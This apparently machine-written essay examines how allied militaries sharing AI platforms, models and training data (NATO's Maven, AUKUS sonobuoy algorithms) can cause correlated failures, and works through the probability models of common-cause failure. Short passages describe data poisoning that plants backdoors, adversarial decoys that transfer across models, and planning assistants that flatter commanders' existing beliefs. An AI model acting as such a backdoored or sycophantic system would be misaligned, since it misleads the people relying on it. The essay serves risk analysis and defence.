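# Correlated Failure Risk When Allied Militaries Share AI Systems

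## What allied forces share and when their failures are linked

Allied armed forces buy the same AI products, exchange models and pool training data, mostly so that they can fight together. This sharing may also make their failures correlated, meaning that the failures occur together more often than they would if they were independent. The question is whether shared AI makes correlated failure likely in a coalition, and how good the evidence is.

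Suppose three air forces patrol the same front in different aircraft that all use the same target-recognition model, trained on labelled pictures to tell a missile launcher from a lorry. The enemy sets out an inflatable decoy unlike anything in those pictures. The model on the first aircraft labels it a launcher with high confidence, and the other two aircraft produce the same label because they run the same model. A headquarters that receives matching reports from three nations may well count them as three independent confirmations, although they amount to only one.

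The case is invented, but MarineLink's *AUKUS Defense Ministers Agree to Bolster Security* reproduces a statement in which Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States promise "common" AI algorithms on systems that include the P-8A patrol aircraft. The weakness in the case is also familiar. Models lose accuracy when conditions differ from those of their training, which researchers call distribution shift, and according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), such failures have no simple explanation or reliable cure. Human crews also make mistakes, but rarely all the same one. Scharre (2016) drew this contrast in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* for weapons that choose their own targets, arguing that a flaw in one is likely to be in every identical copy, while thousands of people will almost never make exactly the same error.

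The three air forces did not need to share a model to fight together. Interoperability is the ability of different forces' systems to exchange data and work together, whether or not they are the same. Commonality is the use of the same system, component or model by several forces. NATO (2022) treats commonality as one of three levels of standardization, along with compatibility (products work together without trouble) and interchangeability (one product can replace another). Its policy is to standardize as far as interoperability requires. According to NATO's *Interoperability* (2012), allies do not necessarily need common equipment, but their equipment must be able to connect and exchange data.

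Allied aircraft can send reports in the same message format without running the same AI model. The format fixes where the position, time and type of target go in each report. NATO members agree on such formats in standardization agreements, or STANAGs, which NATO's *Standardization* (2022) describes as covering everything from ammunition sizes to the exchange of intelligence. Any program that writes the format correctly will do, so three nations could run three unrelated models and still read one another's reports. The air forces in the example share an implementation, the model itself, so they also share every mistake it makes. In practice, systems that share a standard often share implementations too. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that devices on the internet need the same protocols to interoperate, but they also run on a few operating systems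 and cloud services, which no protocol requires.

### The layers at which forces converge

Allied forces can share some parts of their AI and keep others separate. A platform is software that gathers data and hosts applications and AI models. One example is the Maven Smart System, which supports any AI model, according to NATO (2026). A base model is a large pre-trained model that developers use to build several products or adapted versions. Each layer in the table can fail in its own way, and the faults listed are illustrative.

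| Layer | What the forces have in common | One possible shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Data standard | The format and meaning of messages | The format has no field for doubt, so every force passes on guesses as firm identifications |
| Platform | The software that gathers data and hosts models | A bad update shifts the map position of every target |
| Base model | The pre-trained model beneath each force's product | One painted pattern fools every product made from the model |
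| Training data | The pictures, recordings or text from which models learn | A mislabelled batch teaches separately built models the same error |
| Cloud and communications | Data centres, networks and satellites | An outage cuts every force off from its models |
| Supplier | The firm that builds and maintains the product | An intruder in the firm's update server alters every customer's software |

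Convergence at the lower layers is easy to miss. Two defence ministries may buy differently named products from different firms and never learn that both use the same base model. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) rates the risk of correlated failure highest where all agents use the same base model, but finds that some risk remains where different models have similar designs, overlapping training data or similar training methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns that models built separately may have the same vulnerabilities because they come to process information in similar ways.

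Machine-learning researchers use "architecture" to mean the internal design of a model, such as the transformer, which most language models use. Military engineers use it to mean the layout of a whole system, meaning which computers, links and programs it has and how they connect. Below, "model architecture" means a model's internal design, and "system layout" means the arrangement of the whole system.

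A monoculture is a population of users who depend on the same or nearly the same system. The term comes from farming, where one blight can destroy a whole crop. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI agents interact, argues that AI tends towards monoculture because only well-funded developers can train the most advanced models. There are therefore few such models, and a great many agents will probably run on them, inheriting the same ways of failing, security holes and biases. Overlap in training data makes this worse, and training new models on text that older models wrote may do so too. The survey also notes that newcomers such as China's DeepSeek, with strong and cheaper models, work against this trend. They are little help to a NATO air force, however, because it is unlikely to use a Chinese model in a targeting system.

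Hammond and colleagues' passage on homogeneity contains no measurements and concerns AI agents in general. It applies to a coalition only if the allies' military products rely on the same few models, which procurement records would have to show. Their proposed remedies are easier to apply. One is diversity, which means deliberately using different systems for the same job and is meant to keep them from failing together. Others are to watch for correlated behaviour and to release updates gradually, so that a faulty version reaches one air force before the others.

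### What independence means

Two systems fail independently if the failure of one doesn't change the probability that the other has failed. Copies of one model don't fail independently, because when one has failed, the others are more likely to have failed too.

Suppose three allied aircraft each carry a model that gets a new decoy wrong one time in ten. If the models fail independently, a decoy fools all three about once in a thousand times and at least one about 27 times in a hundred. If the aircraft run identical models on the same view, a decoy fools all three one time in ten and otherwise fools none. Sharing a model therefore leaves each aircraft's reliability and the average number of mistakes unchanged, and it makes it more likely that none of them is fooled. But when one aircraft is fooled, the others are too, so they can't catch its mistake. How much this matters depends on whether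 the allies were relying on one another as a check or a reserve, which is a large part of why countries have allies.

Engineers and statisticians describe the correlation within a group of systems with an effective number, which is the number of independent systems the group is equivalent to. Three perfectly independent models count as three, and three identical models given identical inputs count as one. Real groups mostly fall between these extremes. Even three models built in isolation would probably count as fewer than three, because a very good decoy is hard for any model to recognize. It is therefore fairer to compare a shared model with how separately built models actually fail than with perfect independence.

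A less accurate model can also be the better choice for an ally if its errors are more independent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that researchers should often prefer an AI safety method that fails more often if its failures coincide less with those of other methods. The same reasoning applies to aircraft. Suppose one aircraft's model errs on one decoy in ten. If an ally's aircraft uses a copy of that model, the chance that a decoy fools both remains one in ten. If the ally instead uses a model that errs on one decoy in five, but independently, the chance falls to one in fifty.

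### Common causes, cascades and lost services

The decoy produces a common-cause failure, in which several units fail from one shared cause. The International Electrotechnical Commission's definition adds that engineers would otherwise consider the units independent, and the commission warns that such failures make redundancy less effective. Many writers also call this a "common-mode failure", but the International Atomic Energy Agency reserves that term for units that fail in the same way, as the three aircraft do. In *Common Cause Failures and Cascading Failures*, Xie, Lundteigen and Liu distinguish the root cause from the coupling factor, the characteristic that exposes several units to it. Here the decoy is the root cause and the common model is the coupling factor. An alliance can decide how many of its aircraft run the same model, even though it cannot stop its enemies from building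 decoys.

In a different case, each air force has its own separately built model, and the decoy fools only one of them. An aircraft using that model reports a false launcher over the data link in the correct format. The second air force accepts the report as fact and plans a strike, and the third moves its tankers out of range. This is a cascading failure, in which one unit's failure makes others fail. The error spread because the forces' systems were interoperable, even though they shared no model.

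Hammond and colleagues distinguish this kind of spread, which they call error propagation, from homogeneity, and they tested it in a small experiment. They had GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles and answer the same factual questions after each rewrite. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite, with no attacker involved. Current models would surely do better, but a military report that passes through several AI summaries on its way up a chain of command runs the same kind of risk.

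In a third version of the case, all three air forces run their models in one data centre, and a power failure there disables all the models. Losing a shared service differs from being fooled by the decoy in a way that matters to a commander, because crews know at once that they have lost their recognition model but cannot tell from their screens that a launcher is made of rubber.

The categories overlap somewhat, since the IAEA lists an unintended cascade among the possible causes of a common-cause failure. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. Using different models helps against the decoy. It helps much less with a headquarters that accepts every incoming report, which needs to check reports on receipt, and it does not help at all in a power cut, which requires a local copy.

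The harm from a shared error depends on the checks between the model's output and the use of a weapon. Scharre compared several anti-radar weapons, supposing that they all used the same targeting software with the same error. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has picked, and the operator can stop firing after one bad shot. The Harpy munition circles over a wide area for more than two and a half hours in search of radars. An armed drone that needed no approval for its targets could keep attacking the wrong ones until it ran out of missiles. Scharre advises considering the damage that all autonomous weapons of one type could do if they began to fail at the same time. In a coalition, that total has to include the allies' weapons.

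### Three routes for a shared fault

A shared AI fault could reach a coalition through hostile input, flawed data or misalignment.

Hostile input is anything an enemy puts in front of a model to make it err, such as a pattern on a roof or a sentence buried in an intercepted document. If all the allies run the same model, an attack that works on one of them should work on all, provided their sensors produce similar data. If they run different models, the risk of a shared failure depends on how well an attack made against one model works on another, which is called transfer.

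Flawed data harms a model earlier, during training. The flaw may be accidental, as when every picture in a pooled collection comes from one summer in one desert. It may also come from data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data. Poisoning can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, so the model still passes ordinary tests. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) names three common resources that attackers can poison: machine-learning software tools, pre-trained models and training datasets. An attacker who alters only a small portion of a dataset may teach a false pattern to every system trained on it. The inflatable launcher involves both flawed data and hostile input, since the enemy supplied the object and a gap in the training pictures made it work.

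Misalignment is a model's pursuit of aims or habits that its developers and users did not intend. The idea applies better to language models than to picture classifiers. For example, three national staffs might use planning assistants built from one base model, whose training rewarded answers that people liked. Each assistant would lean towards whatever its commander already believed. If the commanders started from the same mistaken view, all three would get support for it, and their agreement would look like evidence when they compared notes. This could happen without any enemy action or identifiable error in the data. Hammond and colleagues warn that even agents that each serve their own users faithfully can produce disasters when they interact.

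### The state of the evidence

No published study has measured how often the AI systems of allied forces fail together. Measuring this would require knowing which model each force runs, which inputs the model got wrong, and when. Armed forces have good reasons to keep all of that secret.

The evidence is therefore indirect. Contracts and standards show what allies have in common, but not how it fails. Probability theory gives the size of the effect if the degree of dependence is known. Laboratory experiments have measured some of that dependence, but in other systems. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reviews two lines of this work, which found that hostile inputs made for one model also defeated others, and that programs written by different AI models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Other experiments concern poisoned data. *Inferred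 Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that deployed language models from different providers pick the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. Evidence from outside AI includes failures of widely used civilian software, the precautions of nuclear and aviation engineers, and military accidents, some of which came from systems that allies shared and some from systems that could not exchange data.

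None of this evidence was gathered to study coalitions, and applying it to one could overstate or understate the risk of linked failures. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports experiments with AI agents in simulated financial markets, where two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. If that held for military AI, an alliance that bought from several suppliers would get less independence than it expected. But the paper leaves open whether the pattern holds outside finance, and a trading agent has little in common with a program that looks for launchers from the air.

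## What contracts and standards show about convergence

Allied forces' public standards and contracts reveal a good deal about which data formats and platforms they share, but very little about which AI models they run, even though shared models are the most likely source of shared mistakes.

### What NATO asks of its members

NATO's members adopted an AI strategy in 2021 and revised it in 2024. It is based on six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the mitigation of bias. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the Estonian think tank ICDS, describes the strategy as an ethical and operational baseline, which seems fair. Reliability, for example, means that each system has a defined use and that its makers test its safety and robustness within that use. Two air forces could meet this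 standard with the same target-recognition model or with two unrelated ones. The strategy also calls for allied AI systems to be interoperable, but not for any member to adopt a particular model.

The standardization agreements are more exact, but they don't require common models either. Rozouvan reported in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (2026) that NATO's Maven Smart System complies with two of them. STANAG 4774 sets the format of the label that shows how secret a piece of information is and who may see it, and STANAG 4778 sets how software binds that label to the data. A typed weather report can comply with both, and so can the output of any AI model.

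Federated Mission Networking has a broader scope. It grew out of the network that NATO and its partners built for the war in Afghanistan. Each country brings its own network to an operation and connects it to the others under common specifications for protocols, services and operating procedures. The participants issue these specifications in successive versions called spirals. A country's chat, maps and message traffic have to work with everyone else's, but the country can buy the software from any supplier.

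The strategy, the agreements and the network specifications call for common principles and interfaces, but do not mandate a common model. Where allies run the same model, they chose to buy it or build it together. An alliance that wanted more variety in its models would not have to repeal any standard.

NATO might want to add a label that identifies the AI model behind a report. A headquarters can use a STANAG 4774 label to check whether it may pass a report to the Finns, but not to find out which model made the identification. If the three aircraft that reported the inflatable launcher had each attached their model's name and version, the headquarters could have seen that all three confirmations came from the same model.

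### NATO buys a platform

NATO itself made the most important common purchase. On 25 March 2025 its technology agency, the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), finished buying the Maven Smart System from Palantir, an American data-analysis company. NCIA bought it for Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations. According to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), the process took six months from stating the requirement to buying the system, making it one of the fastest in NATO's history.

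One reason for the speed is that Palantir had no competitor. SHAPE, the headquarters of NATO's operations command, confirmed a sole-source purchase and said Maven was already in use in nine NATO nations (Rozouvan, *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*, 2025). An official at NATO's other strategic command said Maven would be present at that year's interoperability exercise, where allies check that their systems work together, but for technical reasons would not undergo the official tests there.

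Maven takes in data from satellites, radars and other sensors, older command systems, and other firms' applications. It fits the data into an ontology, a common scheme of what the objects are and how they relate, so that a vehicle seen in a drone picture and mentioned in a written report can appear as one item on one map. AI models then work on the combined data. NCIA lists the uses as intelligence fusion and targeting, battlefield awareness, planning, and faster decisions. In AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026), Colonel Arnel David, the American officer in charge of the project, says Palantir's engineers supply the software and military users build applications on it. David's team had connected 15 systems in less than a year.

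Each of those connections involves translation, and a translation error could reach every headquarters on the platform. If the link to one country's radar read heights in feet as heights in metres, all the headquarters would see the same aircraft in the wrong place, even if each ran a different AI model. The consequences would grow as the platform became more closely connected to weapons. David told the same audience that NATO was moving to connect a "multinational sensor-shooter kill chain", the sequence from detecting a target to firing at it.

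Maven has spread quickly through NATO's command structure. By March 2026 it was in place at SHAPE in Belgium and at the joint force command in Brunssum in the Netherlands. The command in Norfolk, Virginia, was due to start integrating it in April or May (Rozouvan, 2026, *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System*). Vice Admiral James Morley, Norfolk's deputy commander, said NATO was still "at the foothills" of understanding what Maven could do, and urged care over how data enters and leaves it.

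On 22 June 2026 Maven reached what NATO called "full technical operational capability", which the press usually calls full operational capability. NCIA had certified that the system met all of the operations command's requirements, and a separate board had cleared it for NATO's classified network. The same announcement described installation across all the subordinate headquarters as further work. The milestone therefore shows that the product is finished and approved, but not that every NATO staff relies on it.

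NATO has not disclosed what it paid for Maven. The figure of 480 million in some reports comes from a Pentagon contract. AFCEA records that the US Army awarded Palantir $480 million over five years for a Maven prototype in 2024, the year before NATO's purchase, and that the ceiling later rose to almost $1.3 billion. Fox and Lion's news digest *Palantir Says NATO Maven AI Has No Kill Switch After Starlink* (2026) attributes the figure to a €480 million NATO deal.

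Individual countries have also bought the platform. The Pentagon has made Maven its core military software and Ukraine uses it widely, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*. Poland signed a five-year contract worth roughly $300 million on 27 November 2026 (The News International, *Poland signs major $300 million contract with Palantir over five years*, 2026). The Polish forces will call the platform Saturn, according to Jones (2026) in *Poland signs AI deal with ‘controversial’ US tech firm Palantir*. Counting platforms by name would therefore list Saturn and Maven separately, even though they are the same platform.

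There is no full public list of the armed forces that use Maven, which would be the simplest measure of convergence. The report of SHAPE's statement did not name the nine nations. Palantir does not disclose its European clients or what they buy, as Brommersma and Cadwalladr note in *'A new kind of power'* (2026). Their investigation traced business with at least 11 European governments, but that count includes ministries and police forces, so it is not a count of armies.

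### Which models the platform runs

NATO says its open platform can host models from the French company Mistral AI and the American company Meta, and that more will follow. Nothing else about the language models is public, including which versions NATO runs, what each one is used for, and whether a headquarters may choose its own. NATO's announcements do not name any model that recognizes objects in images, the kind that failed in the launcher example.

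An open platform could increase or reduce the variety of AI models NATO uses. A headquarters could give the same intercepted document to a Mistral model and a Meta model and look into any disagreement. Alternatively, SHAPE could pick one model as the default, and every headquarters below it would inherit that choice along with the software. Both outcomes fit what NATO has published. The second seems more likely because busy staffs tend to keep default settings, but this is a guess.

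Knowing the versions would also help, because both companies have released models whose weights, the numbers a model learns in training, anyone can download. If NATO relies on one of these, an enemy can practise attacks on a copy of the same base model. Against a private or heavily adapted version, the enemy has to develop an attack on a similar model and hope it also works on NATO's.

Other suppliers add some variety on top of the base models. David named companies from France, Germany, Finland and the United Kingdom whose products already work inside Maven. NATO's start-up programme, DIANA, had just chosen ten more prototypes from 425 applications. These firms' products presumably make different mistakes, but they take their data from the same platform, so a fault in its ontology could cause errors in all of them.

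### Shared models and data in AUKUS

The best official evidence that allies share the models themselves comes from AUKUS, the partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. In July 2025, during the exercise Talisman Sabre, an Australian P-8A submarine-hunting aircraft carried AI for the first time. The algorithms collect, analyse and classify sound data from sonobuoys, floating devices that listen underwater, so that the crew can find submarines sooner. According to the Australian Department of Defence, the three countries developed the algorithms together and used data from the sonobuoys of all three. All three fly the P-8A, but as of June 2026 the algorithms had not yet reached the British aircraft.

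*AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025), the Australian Department of Defence's account of the flight, reports that the partners pooled resources to build several algorithms and models and tried new iterations against each other during the exercise. This is a sensible way to find the best one, but if all three air forces then field it, they will lose the variety that could have limited correlated failure. The department does not say what the partners plan to do with the others. Keeping one as a second opinion would probably cost little, since they have already paid to develop it.

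Wing Commander Kate Conroy, who oversees the responsible use of AI in the project, called the system "a helper, not a decider" and said that the operators always stay in control. This kind of human control works well against false alarms, because the operator can check them, but less well against misses. If a new type of submarine produces sounds that the shared model classes as background noise, no alarm appears on any of the three nations' aircraft, and the operators have nothing to check. Crews might still hear the submarine themselves if they keep listening as carefully as they did before they had the model.

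AUKUS has also pooled training data. In an announcement by the Australian Department of Defence (2024), the American official Kimberly Sablon said that the coalition was stronger because it no longer trained AI and autonomous systems on US operational data alone. A model trained on recordings from three navies has data on more waters and more kinds of vessel, so it should make fewer mistakes. But everyone who trains on the pool will share the remaining mistakes, including any caused by recordings that one partner mislabelled. By Sablon's account, the earlier practice was to train on one country's data, which would also have given every user the same gaps, and more of them. Pooling looks better than that practice, but worse than training three models on three national collections, which no AUKUS document describes as the alternative.

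The partners have exchanged finished models too. The British government reported that the three countries swapped AI models at a trial in Wiltshire in April 2023 and retrained them while the drones were in the air. An ally that receives a model this way also inherits the effects of any gaps in the model's training data, and may have no way of finding those gaps.

The same programme also connects systems that each nation designs separately. Sablon spoke of federating AI capabilities across the coalition, and Commodore Rachel Singleton, then head of the UK's Defence AI Centre, said the aim was to make the national systems interoperable. At a British army experiment in March 2026, the partners exchanged mission data and sensor information between their national platforms through a shared command hub. When three nations connect three different designs, each design keeps its own mistakes, though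 errors can still pass between them. AUKUS is therefore connecting national systems in the drone trials while building one set of algorithms for submarine hunting. It has published nothing to suggest that it considered correlated failure when choosing between these approaches.

### Governments that are buying something else

Several European governments are moving away from the common platform. France is developing its own, Arcadia, which it tested during a NATO exercise in 2026. Alexandre Lahousse, deputy head of the French procurement agency, told Reuters that Arcadia would have several suppliers, with at least some contracts due by the end of 2026 and a version ready for field use by mid-2027. Germany wants to deploy a platform in 2027 and has shortlisted a handful of products, none of them Palantir's. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that these would not match Palantir,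 but expected them to deliver about 80 per cent of what Germany needs within a year. The Netherlands uses some Palantir software and wants a European replacement within two years, probably from a mix of Dutch and other European firms.

Other countries have rejected Palantir without announcing a replacement. Brommersma and Cadwalladr found that the Swiss military, which is outside NATO, had repeatedly rejected the company's software on national security grounds. Denmark was in advanced talks over a major purchase but dropped the deal after President Trump's threats against Greenland.

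The newest rival is Clarity, which the German company Helsing launched on 11 November 2026. According to Stanciuc's *Helsing Clarity aims to ‘connect what is seen to what is struck’* (2026), it runs hundreds of AI agents on the customer's own servers and follows NATO standards so it can connect to any maker's weapons. Helsing did not disclose whether any armed force uses it. The company has offered to deliver a first version to the German brigade in Lithuania within months, according to InternetUA's *Європа шукає альтернативи американському військовому софту Palantir* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Reuters' reporting.

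Clarity has a rule that directly addresses false confirmation. Before it puts a target forward, it requires agreement between independent sources, a high level of confidence and an operator's approval. How much protection this gives depends on what counts as independent. A drone and a satellite have separate sensors, so a cloud that blocks one's view may not affect the other's. But if the same model interprets both images, a decoy that it misidentifies from one angle has a fair chance of being misidentified from the other. Clarity's agents also share the same ontology and body of evidence. Helsing has not explained whether the independence requirement applies to the models or only to the sensors.

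None of this guarantees that Europe will use many different systems. Some of the alternatives already have several customers. The Danish company Systematic, for example, sells its command program SitaWare to the German armed forces and some NATO bodies. If Clarity succeeds, Helsing will want to sell it to every European army. A platform built in Paris or Berlin could also easily run a Mistral model, which NATO's Maven can already run.

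### The argument over a common platform

Most people who have studied AI in alliances have worried that allies will have too little in common. In *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Erik Lin-Greenberg argued that AI could make it harder for allies to fight together. Some would adopt it faster than others, governments would hesitate to share sensitive data, and incompatible formats would make the data hard to use even when shared. These problems are real, and a common platform is an obvious answer. Admiral Pierre Vandier, the French officer who heads NATO's transformation command, has argued for one in Politico.

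NATO's top commander, the American general Alexus Grynkewich, bases the case for Palantir on performance. He told Reuters that nothing else found so far could combine such varied data and interpret it as flexibly. Some European officials agree that Europe has no company of comparable scale and experience. Derk Boswijk, the Dutch minister responsible for arms procurement, thinks Europe has plenty of knowledge in the field but that it is too fragmented. An army that waits two years for a home-grown system also has to manage in the meantime.

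Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, makes the same argument more bluntly. In September 2026, he said that French limits on American software were "backfiring" (Kitson, *Palantir chief says France's digital sovereignty push 'backfiring'*, 2026). In Warsaw on 27 November, the day of the Polish contract, he called Europe's innovation officials half-idiots or cowards (Belfiore, *Demi idiots*, 2026). Karp sells the product, so his opinion is weak evidence. Grynkewich's opinion deserves more weight, although a commander can praise a system for combining data without vouching for how it fails.

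There are also safety arguments for a common platform, and they are stronger than its sellers make them sound. More users find more faults, and one correction can reach all of them at once. A small country that built its own system would have less money to test it. Models could even be easier to compare on one platform that hosts several of them than across a dozen national systems that cannot exchange results.

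European officials' objections are mostly about control. The head of Germany's cyber command ruled out Maven in April 2026, calling it "inconceivable" that a private company's employees should have access to the national military database, as Gray reported in *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system* (2026). Palantir replies that customers decide whether its staff take part at all, and that it has no "kill switch". It gave the second assurance after Ukraine reported restrictions on the Starshield satellite service. General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the French army staff, asked whether France should adopt Maven "blindly" or look for other solutions. Oren (2026) sums up the dispute in *Palantir’s clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty* as one over who controls the infrastructure, who can access the information and how freely governments can choose.

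Those are questions of sovereignty, and a government can settle all of them without making correlated error any less likely. Suppose that France, Germany and the Netherlands all bought the same European platform with the same European model, ran it on their own servers and staffed it only with their own citizens. No foreign power could switch it off or read the data, but all three countries would still mistake the inflatable launcher for a real one. If they instead rented unrelated models from three American firms, they would make fewer mistakes in common, but the US government could quickly cut off all three.

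Worries about sovereignty and about correlated failure sometimes lead to the same purchase. If Germany buys a different platform from Poland's because it distrusts an American supplier, the alliance gets some variety as a by-product, which may be worth the missing 20 per cent of performance. But nobody responsible for that variety is checking whether the German system uses the same base model or training pictures as the Polish one, because sovereignty doesn't require it. General Christian Freuding, who heads the German army, came closest to this concern when he raised the question of who will train the AI, along with data protection and whether the platforms will work together.

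American policy contains the same ambiguity. In May 2026 the Pentagon went from one supplier of frontier AI models to eight, amid the dispute with Anthropic that led it to remove the company's Claude models. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, described dependence on one supplier as being "single-threaded", a programming term for software that does one task at a time. Having eight suppliers lets the Pentagon carry on if it loses one, but it protects against shared mistakes only if different companies' models make different errors and someone puts the same question to more than one of them. A department that uses one company's model for logistics and another's for intelligence has no second model to check answers against in either field.

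According to the ICDS brief, US policy now puts speed first and has set aside many of the concerns behind NATO's strategy. Europeans had assumed that AI-enabled weapons from the United States would continue to follow the principles that NATO agreed. If the US government relaxes its testing, every ally that bought the product relies on the same weaker tests, unless it tests the product itself.

### What the public record leaves out

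It is well documented that NATO's headquarters and several national forces use common platforms. It is also well documented that AUKUS members have jointly developed at least one family of models, though the published evidence comes from trials. Governments do not publish which base model and version each force runs, what data it was trained on, or when each force installs an update.

An enemy who knew the exact version of a recognition model could start designing decoys for it, but that is no reason for allies to keep the information from one another. NATO may already hold a classified register of which members use which models, which would let its planners answer many questions that outsiders can only guess at. It is just as possible that no such register exists, because procurement officials have to show that a product meets a standard and stays under national control, and neither task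 involves asking what allies' products contain. The published contracts and standards would allow Poland's Saturn, when it enters service alongside NATO's Maven, to run the same language model or an entirely different one.

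## Probability models of shared failure

Public records do not show which AI models allied forces share, but probability theory can show how much sharing them would matter. Suppose five allied forces each use a model to spot attack drones, and each model misses a given drone with probability 0.05. The enemy sends one drone on a route past all five. Any force that recognizes it can warn the others, so the drone gets through only if all five miss it.

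Suppose five allied forces each use a model that misses 5% of drones. If the models fail independently, the chance that all five miss the same drone is 0.05 to the fifth power, about 0.0000003, or one drone in three million. If all five forces run the same model on the same kind of picture, the chance is 0.05, or one drone in twenty. Sharing leaves the expected number of misses unchanged at 0.25 per drone, so a defence ministry that looked only at its own force's record would see no difference between the two cases.

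### The beta-factor model

Real coalitions presumably fall between these extremes. Reliability engineers often model this middle ground with the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of each unit's failures comes from a cause that disables every unit at once, and the rest are independent. If β is 0.1, then 0.005 of each force's 0.05 probability of missing the drone is common to all five forces. The remaining 0.045 is independent, and the chance that all five miss in that way is negligible. The drone therefore gets past everyone with a probability of about 0.005. Although nine in ten of each force's failures are independent, this is 16,000 times the probability for fully independent models.

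Adding more allies barely reduces the probability that every force misses the drone. With β at 0.1, that probability is 0.007 for two forces, 0.0051 for three and 0.0050 for five. It cannot fall below 0.005 however many forces are added, but halving β would halve that floor. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) finds a similar floor for AI agents that share a base model, and proves that it holds for any number of agents. The paper's numbers, like the 0.1 here, are illustrative. Nuclear engineers estimate β from records of past failures, but nobody has published such records for allied AI.

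The beta factor model is also crude. *Beta Factor Model*, a page from the software company PTC's manual, explains that the model assumes a common cause makes every unit in the group fail. But a new paint scheme might fool only three of the five forces. Rausand notes in *Common Cause Failures*, a set of lecture slides, that many such models also treat the units as interchangeable, so that any three are as likely to fail together as any other three. That assumption is wrong for a coalition in which three members run the same AI model and two have built their own.

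The risk also depends on how close together the failures occur. Rausand gives the example of gas detectors in a humid room, which all fail from the damp but perhaps a long time apart. If five forces met the same flaw weeks apart, whoever noticed it could warn the rest, and the coalition would do better than the formula predicts.

### Missions that need one success and missions that need all

So far one detection has been enough. Now suppose the enemy sends five copies of the drone against five airbases, each defended by a different force, and the operation can go ahead only if all five bases survive. The probability that all five forces recognize the drone is 0.95^5, or about 0.77, if their models are independent, and 0.95 if their models are identical. Sharing a model is better here because it concentrates the misses on a few drone designs, and a single miss is enough to make the operation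 fail.

A commander may still prefer independent models. With them, the commander loses at least one base 23 per cent of the time, but in nine of ten such cases loses only one. With identical models, the commander loses all five bases 5 per cent of the time and otherwise loses none. If losing every base would end the war, that 5 per cent risk may outweigh the 0.95 probability of losing none.

False alarms also complicate the case for independence. Suppose each model mistakes one civil aircraft in twenty for a drone, and any force can raise the alarm. Five independent models will raise at least one false alarm over 23 per cent of civil aircraft, compared with 5 per cent for five identical models. A headquarters can reduce false alarms by acting only when at least three forces agree. With independent models, it would then miss about one drone in 860 and raise false alarms over about the same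 proportion of civil aircraft. With identical models, both error rates would stay at one in twenty.

### Why separately built systems fail together

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) proved that programs built by separate teams generally do not fail independently, even if the teams never communicate and share no code. The paper dealt with conventional software, but its argument applies to any systems built to do the same job, including AI models.

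The proof starts from the difficulty of an input, which is the proportion of all the systems that teams might build for the job that would fail on it. If a drone has difficulty 0.5, half of those systems would miss it. Two systems picked at random both miss it with probability 0.5 × 0.5, so for any one drone they do fail independently. But nobody knows in advance which drone will come. The chance that both systems miss the next one is the average of the squared difficulty over all drones, and the average of a square always equals the square of the average plus the variance, which measures how much the values spread out. Hence:

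P(both fail) = (mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

Unless every drone is equally hard to recognize, the variance is positive and the two systems fail together more often than independent systems would.

Suppose that a tenth of drones are small, plastic and low-flying, with difficulty 0.5, and that every system recognizes all the others. The mean difficulty is still 0.05. Two separately built systems both miss the next drone with probability 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.025, which is ten times the 0.0025 expected under independence. All five miss it with probability of about 0.003, which is 10,000 times the probability under independence and one-sixteenth of the probability with a single shared model.

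In this example, when one force misses a drone, the chance that another force also misses it rises from 0.05 to 0.5. The chance rises even though no fault passes between the systems, because the first miss is evidence that the drone is of the hard kind.

Eckhardt and Lee calculated how varying difficulty affects systems that decide by majority vote. In one of their examples, each program fails on two inputs in 10,000, and the designer wants the vote to be wrong less than once in a billion. Five programs would be enough if they failed independently, but the designer needs 17 when some inputs are harder than others. Adding programs makes the vote less reliable on inputs that most programs get wrong. If 60 per cent of programs get an input wrong, a vote of three fails with probability 0.65 and a vote of five with probability 0.68. A headquarters that followed the majority of allied reports would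 therefore do worse on a drone that difficult as more allies joined.

The theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size. An alliance would need to try many separately built models on one drone to measure its difficulty. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of this work, concludes that the model cannot estimate the reliability of a particular system. But it argues that the model does rule out the common shortcut of claiming that two programs that each fail once in a thousand times will both fail only once in a million. Knight and Leveson also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently, based on an experiment with 27 programs.

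### Systems that are different on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee's teams all work in the same general way, so the same inputs are hard for all of them. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the teams use different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The formula becomes:

P(both fail) = (mean difficulty for A) × (mean difficulty for B) + covariance of the two difficulties

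The covariance is positive if the inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* concludes from this that two systems are no longer bound to do worse together than they would if their failures were independent.

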